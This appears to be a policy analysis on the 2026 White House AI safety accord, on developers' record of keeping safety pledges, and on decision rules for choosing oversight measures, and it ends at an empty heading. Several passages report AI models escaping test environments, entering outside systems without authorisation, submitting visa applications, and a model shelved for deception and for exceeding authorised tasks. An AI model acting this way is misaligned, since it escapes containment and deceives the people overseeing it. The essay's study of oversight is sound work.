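# Safety investments that pay off whether or not frontier AI developers keep their word

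## The promises, the decision and the terms used

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with President Donald Trump on how companies should control the risks of their most capable AI models. Trump has told federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for artificial intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI. Most of the six are frontier developers, meaning they train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Nvidia matters more for the chips it sells to such developers.

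Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four commitments. First, each company should run internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and after release. These controls should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical dangers, and should keep models from breaking into computer systems. Second, an internal team should check that the controls work. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator should check this too. Fourth, an independent board committee should receive reports from all of them and make sure the company fixes what they find.

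The accord had no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists five. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. The fifth deadline is less firm, as the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

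A company could meet all five dates and leave outsiders knowing little more about its models than before. Anyone can find out whether an auditor has a contract, but as Stan points out, the auditor has no deadline for finishing, and none of the five items requires anyone to publish a finding. The auditor is also a developer-paid auditor, chosen and paid by the company, rather than an assigned auditor, chosen and paid by someone else. This difference is likely to matter most when the findings are unwelcome. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objects more broadly that the accord lets the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

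The agreement also sets no penalty for breaking it. The White House announced no enforcement mechanism, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, and Trump instead called the agreement "morally binding". Safety advocates replied that this is not the same as enforceable, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Some pressure comes from outside the text. By mid-October the task force was telling developers to report incidents and warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as quoted by Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Private parties can also sue, and Duball mentions a class action against OpenAI over a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier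 AI Is an Innovative Solution*, takes a friendlier view than Wheeler and calls the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, though one that leaves questions open. Its value depends on what the companies do when keeping it is against their interests, which nobody outside can observe yet. It covers only the companies that signed, which do not include Microsoft, Amazon or any Chinese developer.

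### The decision

A philanthropic funder, a regulator or a legislator who wants to reduce the risk from frontier AI has to decide how much to trust promises like these. The funder has a limited grant budget, the regulator a limited staff, and the legislator perhaps enough political support for one serious bill. Whatever they use on one measure (anything they can pay for or enact) can't be used on another. They have to choose measures now, without knowing whether developers will keep their promises.

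Waiting for better evidence is also risky. In January we will know whether six companies hired auditors, but not whether any of them would hold back a finished model, and lose months of revenue, because an auditor objected. Evidence of that might come only in an emergency, when it would be too late to prepare, since passing a law or training a staff of inspectors can take years. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns against accepting AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". That seems right as an aim, but somebody has to choose and fund the means of producing the evidence before it exists.

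Three scenarios can stand in for what a developer may do:

- It keeps its word: it does what it promised, though it can still make honest mistakes.
- It gives way under pressure: it openly weakens, rewrites or narrowly reads its promises when they become costly.
- It conceals breaches: it breaks promises and hides the fact.

A company may not stay in one of these scenarios. It might keep its word for two years and then break it when a rival pulls ahead, and companies may well differ from one another. Their record so far is evidence of how likely each scenario is, but it isn't conclusive.

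Duball reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the White House that there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety". If that were always true, the middle scenario would hardly arise, because developers would never have to give up much to keep a safety promise. The case for paying attention to that scenario rests on the expectation that sooner or later a test will give a bad result in the same month as a planned release.

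### Frameworks, compute, evaluation and the law

Developers make their most specific promises in safety frameworks. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on the dangers it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a danger threshold. Under a typical clause, if tests show that a model could give real help to somebody making a biological weapon, the developer will not release it until certain safeguards work. The developer chooses the threshold, runs most of the tests and can revise the document.

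Compute is the processing done by AI chips, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, in buildings that draw as much power as a town. This makes compute one of the few inputs to AI that outsiders could in principle count without asking the developer what it intends. Lawmakers use compute to decide which companies a rule should cover, but it is only a rough guide to danger because two models trained with equal compute can have quite different abilities.

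Outside evaluation means that people who do not work for the developer test a model or check the company's safety practices. CGTN (2026) reported that in May 2026 the US government announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate their new models before release. In August the White House was drafting a broader framework for vetting models, but Fortune (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish the framework and that companies could choose whether to take part. Outsiders may therefore learn that the government tested a model but not what would have made it fail.

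Three sets of rules give some promises legal force. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law exactly a year before the accord. Its main duties apply to developers that have over $500 million in yearly revenue and have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations (FLOP). These developers must publish and follow a safety framework, report serious safety incidents to the state, and refrain from retaliating against employees who report grave dangers. Amendments brought New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act close to SB 53, but it sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

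In the European Union, by contrast, the AI Act places duties directly on companies that offer general-purpose models there. The duties are heavier for models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how companies can show that they meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, though the Act still binds Meta. The EU has since finalised the Digital Omnibus, a package that Brookings describes as deferring parts of the AI Act. The main delay applies to rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring, and leaves the duties on general-purpose models in place.

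| Instrument | Status in early December 2026 | Main duty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary; first deadlines on 31 December | Internal controls, internal team, external auditor, board committee | None stated |
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents, normally within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
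| RAISE Act (New York) | Signed December 2025; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Much the same; report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents to EU authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

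Under the two state laws, the developer still writes most of the promise that the state enforces. A Californian developer that finds its framework too burdensome may change it, provided that it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 makes lying about compliance an offence, so it is more useful against a developer that conceals breaches than against one that openly weakens its commitments. The state fines are also small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. No federal statute backs up the state laws. Trump opposes one, Congress is deadlocked, and some of its members have tried to override state AI laws altogether, as Duball recounts. Somebody choosing measures now might reasonably assume that the state laws are in place and are likely, but not certain, to survive.

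### When a measure pays off

A measure pays off if its benefit exceeds its cost, compared with doing nothing. Because both depend on how the developer behaves, the sum has to be done separately for each scenario. For a measure m in a scenario s, the net value is

V(m, s) = B(m, s) − C(m, s)

where B is the expected harm that the measure prevents and C is everything it costs. A measure for which V is above zero in every scenario considered is a no-regret measure. "Doing nothing" means leaving the present arrangements as they are, with the accord and the laws above included. A new rule that obliged developers to publish safety frameworks would therefore score close to zero in California, however valuable such frameworks are, since SB 53 already requires them.

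The money budgeted is often the smaller part of C. A check before release can delay a model and whatever good it would have done, which may include finding security flaws before attackers do. Inspection also puts secrets at risk, because each outsider with access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief could copy) is one more person to bribe or hack. Lost cooperation is the part of C that people most easily forget. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI gave the US government early access by agreement, and several developers have disclosed embarrassing incidents themselves. If every disclosure could become evidence against the company, its lawyers will want fewer disclosures.

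A safety measure can make a developer less cooperative, but this loss is large only if the developer was cooperating in the first place. If the developer conceals breaches, there is very little cooperation to lose. The same measure can therefore have a small drawback in one scenario and a large one in another, even if it works equally well in both.

### Two errors of trust

A decision-maker can trust developers too much or too little. Misplaced trust means relying on a developer that then breaks its word. For example, a funder might spend its whole budget on better danger tests for developers to run on their own models, and the developers might then ignore the results or tune the models to pass. This would waste the money and allow harm that another measure would have prevented.

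Misplaced distrust means treating a developer as an adversary when it would have kept its promises. For example, a regulator might insist on inspectors and long waits before each release. This might only confirm that the developer was keeping its word, while delaying releases, leaking secrets and leading the developer to stop volunteering anything.

In the argument about the accord, Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Duball quotes an interview in which Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, said the only way to reduce the harms is through "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the race between developers. Trump's policy is an example of the first error if developers turn out to be unreliable. Pascal's could be an example of the second if they turn out to be reliable, although liability costs a careful company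 much less than a careless one.

Misplaced trust in a company may end in a public scandal or disaster, while misplaced distrust leaves hardly any trace, because nobody can point to the warning the company would have shared had relations been better. Officials who fear blame may therefore lean towards distrust after an incident and towards trust in quiet years, when checks look like red tape. Neither habit is good evidence of which error is worse, and the answer probably differs from one measure to the next.

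### Honest mistakes

Checks can be useful even when a developer keeps its word, because good intentions don't prevent accidents. Mascellino reports four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models got from a test environment onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed tests in which models reached beyond the environment meant to contain them. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) cites a State Department spokesman as saying that an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications. Such incidents can happen without bad faith. The companies failed to foresee what their models would do, and outsiders with different habits and tests might have caught some of the problems.

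A mistake can be hard to tell from a lapse. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face breach, while executives were pressing for faster testing. An outsider could read that as ordinary misjudgement or as a company giving way under pressure. Either way, a check that would have stopped the breach is worth having.

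The check's value depends on three quantities: the chance p that a dangerous fault gets past the developer's own tests, the chance d that the check then catches it and the developer fixes it, and the loss L if nobody does. The check pays off when p × d × L exceeds its cost. With invented figures of 1,000 units for L, 3 units for the cost and 30% for d, it breaks even when p is 1%. Somebody who trusts the developer completely should still buy the check if they think honest mistakes are more common than that. The weak point is d, because an evaluator who only repeats the developer's tests will catch almost nothing those tests missed.

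A developer that conceals breaches probably lets more faults through, which raises p, but it also hides them from the evaluator, which lowers d. Suppose that p rises to 10% and d falls to 2%. The expected benefit is then 2 units, which is less than the check costs. With an honest developer whose p is 2%, the expected benefit would be 6 units, which is more than the check costs.

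## How far developers have kept their promises

The value of such a check depends on whether a developer keeps its word, and there is now some evidence about that. AI companies have been making formal safety promises since July 2023. Researchers have scored them on those promises, watchdogs have accused several companies of breaking them, and two companies have recently given up something valuable for the sake of safety. But most of this evidence comes from what the companies chose to publish, so it covers some kinds of behaviour much better than others.

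### Scores across the industry

The earliest promises were eight voluntary commitments that President Biden's White House obtained in 2023 and 2024, such as testing models with outsiders, protecting model weights and reporting publicly on models' limits. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies that signed. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave each company a point for every indicator that its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed it had met. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, Apple lowest at 13%, and the average was 53%. Companies did worst on protecting weights, where the average was 17% and eleven, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

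A zero means only that the researchers did not find enough public evidence that a company had kept a commitment, so the scores do not show that companies broke about half their promises. Seven of the eight commitments did not require companies to publish any evidence, and a company with good security may have sound reasons to keep quiet about it. Some signatories hardly develop models, and Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

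The scores could also be too generous. Wang and colleagues used no press reports, leaks or outside analysis, so a company that published a false account of itself would still have received credit. They also didn't try to establish what companies would have done without the commitments. The scores measure how much of what the companies had promised an outsider could confirm from company documents, which was roughly half after a year and a half.

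At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers promised to publish safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of these in December 2025 against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34% and Cohere's lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. The researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

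These scores measure what companies promise, not what they do. The wording of a promise still matters because it determines whether anyone could tell that a company had broken it. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" at the points where a company might have to stop development. A company that has promised only to consider a pause can continue development without breaking its promise. They also found that some revisions had weakened earlier commitments. When a company neither lists nor explains its changes, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a weakened commitment.

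The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, comes closer to judging conduct. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence up to 3 June and a survey that five companies answered. On a scale where 4.0 is an A, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The grades matter less for deciding how far to trust promises than the finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model came near a danger threshold. Some of the new versions depend on what competitors do.

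The Future of Life Institute is not neutral. It has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of its reviewers share that concern, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies whose models anyone can download, because their customers add their own safety controls. The reviewers also chose how much weight to give each indicator, so a different panel might well have moved a company up or down a grade. The finding about pauses is more reliable, since anyone can compare the old policies with the new ones. But the institute concedes that it can't verify what companies report and has to assume they are truthful.

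### Four disputed cases

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI published the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, its safety report on a coding model that was the first it treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its safety framework. At that level the framework seemed to require safeguards against the model misbehaving inside the company, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers. OpenAI conceded in the report that its monitoring of internal use worked only after the fact and would not be adequate for a formal report on such safeguards, but it released the model anyway. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore California's SB 53.

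OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for a model that could also work independently for long periods ("long-range autonomy"), which it judged this model could not do. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the company was confident it had complied with the law. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the documents and found nothing ambiguous in them. The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

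OpenAI's reading may be what the drafters of the framework had in mind. But OpenAI also reported that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and had relied on stand-ins. US government testers had seen the model still finding new results after tens of hours on hard cybersecurity problems. This suggests that the question was open and that OpenAI settled it in favour of releasing the model, though the company could still be right, since steady progress on one kind of task may fall short of what it means by autonomy.

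A week later Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for its Gemini 3 model. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google published its results on a range of benchmarks, including reasoning, mathematics, code, physics and chemistry (*Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation*). In its safety framework, Google promised new risk evaluations whenever an update brought "a material increase in performance".

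In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes how Google responded when the Midas Project, Gallagher's own organisation, asked about those evaluations. A Google spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations still applied. When asked again, the company added that it had done further safety evaluations, which confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week after releasing Deep Think, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, a document describing the model's abilities, limits and tests. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had probably been running on this new model.

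If that inference is right, Google's first answer was misleading, and this case is the closest of the four to concealment. If it is wrong, the dispute is only about whether Google had to publish its evaluations or just carry them out. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), revised that April, requires a full new assessment of a later version of a model only if its abilities have grown materially and Google believes the growth could undermine its case that the risks are acceptable. A jump in scores like Deep Think's would not be enough by itself. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the revision, is favourable overall but criticises the framework for still relying on the company's internal judgement.

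Several companies have committed a more ordinary kind of lapse by publishing safety reports late or not at all. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, which Google described as "forthcoming". British lawmakers later complained and asked Google to define deployment as when the public gets access and to publish its safety reports on a set timeline (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI published no technical safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". Fortune (2025) reported in July that xAI had also released Grok 4 without a safety report, although it had promised in Seoul to be open about its risk assessments. xAI had published a model card for Grok 4 by late August.

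The dispute over xAI's honesty threshold is easier to judge, because the company had promised a specific number. In a framework dated 20 August, xAI (2025) said it would deploy a model only if the model's dishonesty rate on a test called MASK was below 50%. MASK measures how often a model's answers under pressure to lie contradict what it says it believes when asked separately. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated six days after the framework, reports a rate of 71.9% for a model that the company released anyway.

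xAI explained that it had designed the model for coding and did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant, so that the result raised no serious concerns for the time being. It added that the model was weaker than Grok 4 at dangerous tasks. These may be reasonable grounds for thinking the release safe, but the sentence that sets the limit makes no exception for coding models. xAI also acknowledged that the model could serve as a general-purpose chatbot. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that the company never directly admitted to having broken its rule.

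xAI's later models have been within the limit. The *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports a rate of 49%, just under the limit, for the version that reasons before it answers. xAI (2025) then kept the same threshold in the framework it wrote in December to comply with SB 53. The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports a lower rate of 27%, but on a modified version of MASK, and xAI doesn't explain what it modified.

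Anthropic's case is different because nobody accuses it of breaking a rule that was in force. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to commit the company to pause if a model reached a danger threshold before the matching safeguards were ready. Shortly before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, Anthropic published a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy the new law. Gallagher describes it as much thinner, with tiers of risk but no required safeguards for each tier. The detailed promises stayed in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which the law did not enforce. Anthropic removed the commitment to pause from the third version of that policy, issued in February 2026.

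Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, defended dropping the pause by telling TIME that the company could not bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design the original policy, gave another reason. Gallagher quotes him as saying that the old rule created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because finding that a model was dangerous would have forced a ruinous slowdown. He did not think that Anthropic had made unreasonable calls under that pressure.

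If Karnofsky is right, a strict promise to stop has a drawback that its supporters tend to overlook. The people who judge whether a model is dangerous work for the company that would have to stop, so they may be more likely to call it safe if calling it dangerous would badly hurt the company. On this view, Anthropic gave up a promise it might not have kept in return for more candid assessments. The promise is gone, but outsiders can't easily check whether the assessments became more candid.

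The argument from competition also has some merit, because one company's restraint prevents little harm if a rival already offers an equally capable model with few safeguards. Google reasons this way when it considers the capabilities of other public models in deciding whether a risk is acceptable. But if every developer does the same, the least careful developer sets the standard for all of them.

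### Restraint that cost something

In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

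In this case, a bad test result did come shortly before a planned release, and OpenAI held the model back. This is evidence that OpenAI sometimes keeps its word when doing so is costly, but it is weaker than it may look. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, so OpenAI might have made the same decision out of commercial caution. Outsiders also know of this case because OpenAI acted on the result. If it had released a different model after an equally bad result and kept quiet, they would have no record of that release to weigh against this case.

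On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment work. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. In February the company had removed its promise to pause, and no published rule required it to pause in November.

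Anthropic's delay will probably do little to postpone dangerous abilities. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (AI Futures Project, December 2026) estimated a median postponement of two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of delay. Part of the reason may be that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, as does all of its rivals' work. The estimate is little evidence about Anthropic's sincerity, since a company can give up a lot for a small effect. But it does suggest that one developer's restraint, however sincere, adds rather little safety unless the developer uses the extra weeks well or others follow.

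### Three ways a developer may behave

The three scenarios divide these cases by whether the company kept its promise and, if not, whether outsiders could see that it hadn't. OpenAI seems to have kept its word with GPT-6.1 Astra. xAI's case counts as giving way because the company published the result that broke its promise, so anyone can see the gap. Concealment would mean, for example, leaving out a test result or misdescribing which model the company had tested.

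A company that rewrites a promise counts as giving way even if it had good reasons, as Anthropic would say it did. For a funder or a regulator, those reasons matter less than the loss of the protection they had counted on.

Most of the disputed cases fit fairly well with the scenario in which developers give way, but each also has a reading more favorable to the company. The last column lists what would settle the matter.

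| Case | Reading that favours the company | Reading that counts against it | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | The clause had always required both high cyber ability and autonomy | OpenAI narrowed the clause once a model had met it | Messages showing how staff read the clause before the release |
| Deep Think | Google ran the evaluations it owed and had no duty to publish them | Google launched first and found a justification later | Dated test records, and the identity of the underlying model |
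| Grok Code Fast 1 | xAI had never meant the limit to cover coding models | xAI ignored the limit for a product that it wanted to sell | A record of such an exemption from before the test |
| Anthropic's pause pledge | The pledge distorted safety assessments and bound only one company | Anthropic dropped the pledge because it was about to become expensive | Internal estimates of how close its models were to the threshold |

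All the evidence in the last column is inside the companies. The public record gives good support to the scenario in which developers give way, because four of the leading developers have weakened their pause pledges in public documents. It gives some support to the scenario in which they keep their word. It can establish very little about concealment, because a developer that successfully hides its breaches looks from outside like one that has none.

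A clean record is weak evidence that a developer has kept its promises if breaches are unlikely to be exposed. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 20% chance that a developer is concealing breaches and, if it is, a 10% chance each year that someone exposes it. After two years without an exposure, the chance of concealment falls only to about 17%. A clean record would be stronger evidence if exposure were more likely, which is the purpose of several measures discussed later in this comparison.

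The same difficulty arises when nobody is dishonest. xAI disclosed in its Grok 4.1 report that earlier model cards had contained a mistake. Its test of whether models refuse harmful requests was supposed to cover several languages, but the published results came only from English prompts. xAI found and corrected the mistake itself. Readers of the earlier cards could hardly have noticed it, and would have been no more able to tell if the company had restricted the test on purpose.

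This does not mean that concealment must be common. Hundreds of people may know of a serious breach, and some of them will leave the company and could disclose it. Companies have also published a fair number of embarrassing results that a developer set on hiding things might have been expected to hide, including the 71.9% figure and the admission about internal monitoring. But a company that discloses moderate failings could still hide a grave one, and the stakes have risen since these cases. It therefore seems reasonable to treat the chance of concealment as unknown rather than small.

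Some companies have kept to their promises more closely at some times than at others. OpenAI read its framework narrowly in February 2026 but held back a model in September. xAI broke its honesty limit within a week of publishing it and has kept to it since. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause but later paused anyway. Choosing safety measures by sorting developers into trustworthy and untrustworthy would therefore be a mistake. A company's conduct seems to depend a good deal on how hard the promise is to keep at the time, how close its rivals are and who is watching.

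The critics Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued in July 2024, in a passage Gallagher quotes, that companies will discard their safety policies "once they become inconvenient". In their view, the investors and chip owners who pay for training will not accept promises that reduce their returns, so even a company that begins with safety in mind has to act like any other. Events since then have largely supported this view on pause pledges. The two acts of restraint fit it less well, although a delay of some weeks is not yet a severe test. A law or an inspectorate may last ten years, so whoever pays for one should expect more than one of the scenarios to occur in that time.

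### What a pledge is worth by itself

The cheapest measure for a government or a funder is to ask developers to publish a promise and report regularly on how they are keeping it. Companies have shown that they will agree to this. The White House accord mostly takes this form, but it adds auditors whom the companies hire.

A pledge is most useful when a developer openly backs away from it. The Midas Project could accuse xAI only because the company had published both a limit and a score above it. It could accuse OpenAI because the company had published a framework and a system card that could be compared. The benefit of such a pledge is roughly the chance that somebody notices a retreat, times the chance that anyone then acts on it, times the harm the action prevents. The chance of noticing seems high, at least while a few organisations keep track of the documents, and a funder could support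 that work by paying a few salaries.

Developers look much less likely to act. OpenAI promised to clarify its wording, and xAI's later models scored better, though it is unclear whether criticism was the cause. As of the July index, Anthropic had not restored its pause pledge, and the Future of Life Institute was still urging it to. Exposure alone seems more likely to get developers to make small corrections than to restore a demanding promise.

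SB 53 might help hold developers to their promises, since it gives their published frameworks some legal force. How much is uncertain, because the law leaves it unclear what counts as a violation, as Stelling and colleagues point out. But if the state will enforce whatever a company writes down, the company has a reason to write down less, which is how Gallagher interprets Anthropic's decision to have a thin document for the law and a detailed one outside it.

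Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, has argued that leaving the content of frameworks to the companies is arguably a strength of SB 53, since the technology changes too fast for legislators to set the right standards. Gallagher agrees that legislators shouldn't write the technical rules, but wants an independent body to do so, much as an independent board writes accounting standards in the United States. The record of the past year seems to support Gallagher on who should write the rules, though it doesn't show that such a body could keep up with the technology.

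If a developer keeps its word, a pledge helps a little. Staff know what their company has committed to, rivals can copy the better ideas, and outsiders can point out gaps. But most leading developers already have safety frameworks, so one more general promise would change hardly anything.

A pledge with self-reporting does nothing directly against a developer that conceals breaches, because the developer writes the reports. It may even do harm. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can give the illusion of significant action where a company has changed nothing. A legislator who believes the reports may then decide against paying for inspectors. The bare pledge costs little, but it isn't a no-regret measure if the loss of inspectors is counted against it.

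The case is stronger for making existing promises more precise. xAI's limit was lax, allowing a model to lie on almost half of the test's questions, but it was a number, so no one could dispute that the company had exceeded it. OpenAI's clause dealt with a more serious danger, but ten months later people could still reasonably disagree about whether the company had broken it. Regulators could ask for numerical thresholds, a named test, and a dated list of changes with reasons.

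Precise promises also have a weakness if the developer does the measuring. A developer whose model scores 51% against a limit of 50% can retrain the model, but it can also adjust the test, run it again or classify the model as exempt. Karnofsky's worry about strict rules applies here too, because a more precise limit puts more pressure on whoever produces the score. A precise promise is therefore most useful when someone other than the developer can repeat the measurement.

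## Choosing a decision rule when the odds of bad faith are disputed

A decision-maker who knew the probability that a developer would break its promises could weight each measure's possible results by their probabilities and choose the measure with the best average. The record so far doesn't establish that probability. Two advisers who have read the same documents might put it at 10% and 60%, and neither could show that the other was wrong. Policy analysts call this deep uncertainty, meaning that the parties to a decision don't know, or can't agree on, the relevant probabilities. *AI under great uncertainty* (Nordström, 2021) argues that officials deciding whether to use AI in public services face even broader uncertainty, because they may not have identified all the options and consequences.

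Several decision rules work without agreed probabilities. They can lead to different measures, so the choice of rule can determine which measures get funded.

### Five rules

Each rule starts from the net value V(m, s), which is the benefit minus the cost of measure m in scenario s.

- Expected value: multiply each V(m, s) by the scenario's probability p(s) and add up the results, so that EV(m) = Σ p(s) × V(m, s). Pick the measure with the largest EV.
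- Dominance: measure m dominates measure n if V(m, s) ≥ V(n, s) in every scenario and V(m, s) > V(n, s) in at least one. Discard n.
- Maximin: find each measure's worst result, min over s of V(m, s). Pick the measure whose worst result is best.
- Minimax regret: for each scenario, work out the regret R(m, s) = [max over n of V(n, s)] − V(m, s), the gap between what m yields and what the best available measure would have yielded. Pick the measure whose largest regret is smallest.
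- Robust satisficing: set an acceptable level t and count the scenarios in which V(m, s) ≥ t. Pick the measure with the highest count.

Of the five rules, only expected value requires probabilities. Dominance is the least controversial, because a dominated measure never turns out better than the one that dominates it, but it seldom narrows a list to one. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret as a less pessimistic alternative to maximin. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) describes a looser form of robust satisficing, which is to decide what outcome would be good enough and then seek the option that gives it "under the widest set of circumstances".

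### A small example

Suppose a funder can pay for only one of two measures. Measure X might be improved danger tests for developers to run on their own models. It yields 8 units if developers keep their word and −4 if they ignore or manipulate the results. Measure Y might be help for hospitals to cope with an attack, and it yields 3 units either way. These figures are invented. "Bad faith" here covers both concealing information and openly backing away from commitments, whatever the reasons.

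| Measure | Developers keep their word | Developers act in bad faith | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8 | −4 | −4 | 7 |
| Y | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

Neither X nor Y dominates the other. If developers keep their word, a funder who bought Y gets 8 − 3 = 5 units less than with X. If they don't, a funder who bought X gets 3 − (−4) = 7 units less than with Y. Y has the smaller maximum regret, so it is the choice under minimax regret. It is also the choice under maximin, since its worst payoff is 3 and X's is −4.

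Let q be the probability of bad faith. The expected value of X is 8(1 − q) − 4q, or 8 − 12q, and that of Y is 3, so X is better when q is below 5/12, or about 42%. The adviser who said 10% would buy X and the one who said 60% would buy Y. If they had said 10% and 35%, both would buy X, and they wouldn't need to agree on the probability.

Which measure robust satisficing picks depends on the payoff the funder counts as acceptable. If breaking even is enough, Y is acceptable in both scenarios and X in only one, so the rule picks Y. If the funder wants at least 5 units, X is acceptable in one scenario and Y in neither, so the rule picks X. The funder would be wise to set the level before anyone has worked out which measure it favours.

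### "No-regret" and least regret

Y is a no-regret measure because its benefits exceed its costs in both scenarios. It still has a regret of 5 if developers keep their word, because "regret" here means how far an option falls short of the best one available in that scenario. People often confuse these two meanings.

The term "no-regret" comes from climate policy. Around 1990 governments disagreed about how serious global warming would be, and some looked for policies that would be worth having even if the danger proved small. Insulating a draughty building is the standard example, since it saves fuel in any case. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change later applied "no regrets" to measures whose other benefits, such as cheaper energy and cleaner air, covered their cost even without counting any benefit to the climate. This test compares a measure with doing nothing, while Savage's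 regret compares it with the best thing one could have done, which is much more demanding.

A measure can have the smallest maximum regret without being a no-regret measure. Suppose Y yields 1 in both scenarios instead of 3. Y's largest regret rises to 7 and X's falls to 5, so X is now the minimax-regret choice. But X still does harm if developers act in bad faith, and Y is still the only no-regret measure. A legislator who hears a bill called the "least-regret option" should ask whether its supporters mean that it has the smallest maximum regret or that it is a no-regret measure.

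The no-regret test is also easy to pass. A measure that yields only a tenth of a unit in every scenario passes, and a budget may not cover every measure that does. The test is good for shortening a list of measures, but it can't rank those that remain.

### Robust decision making, step by step

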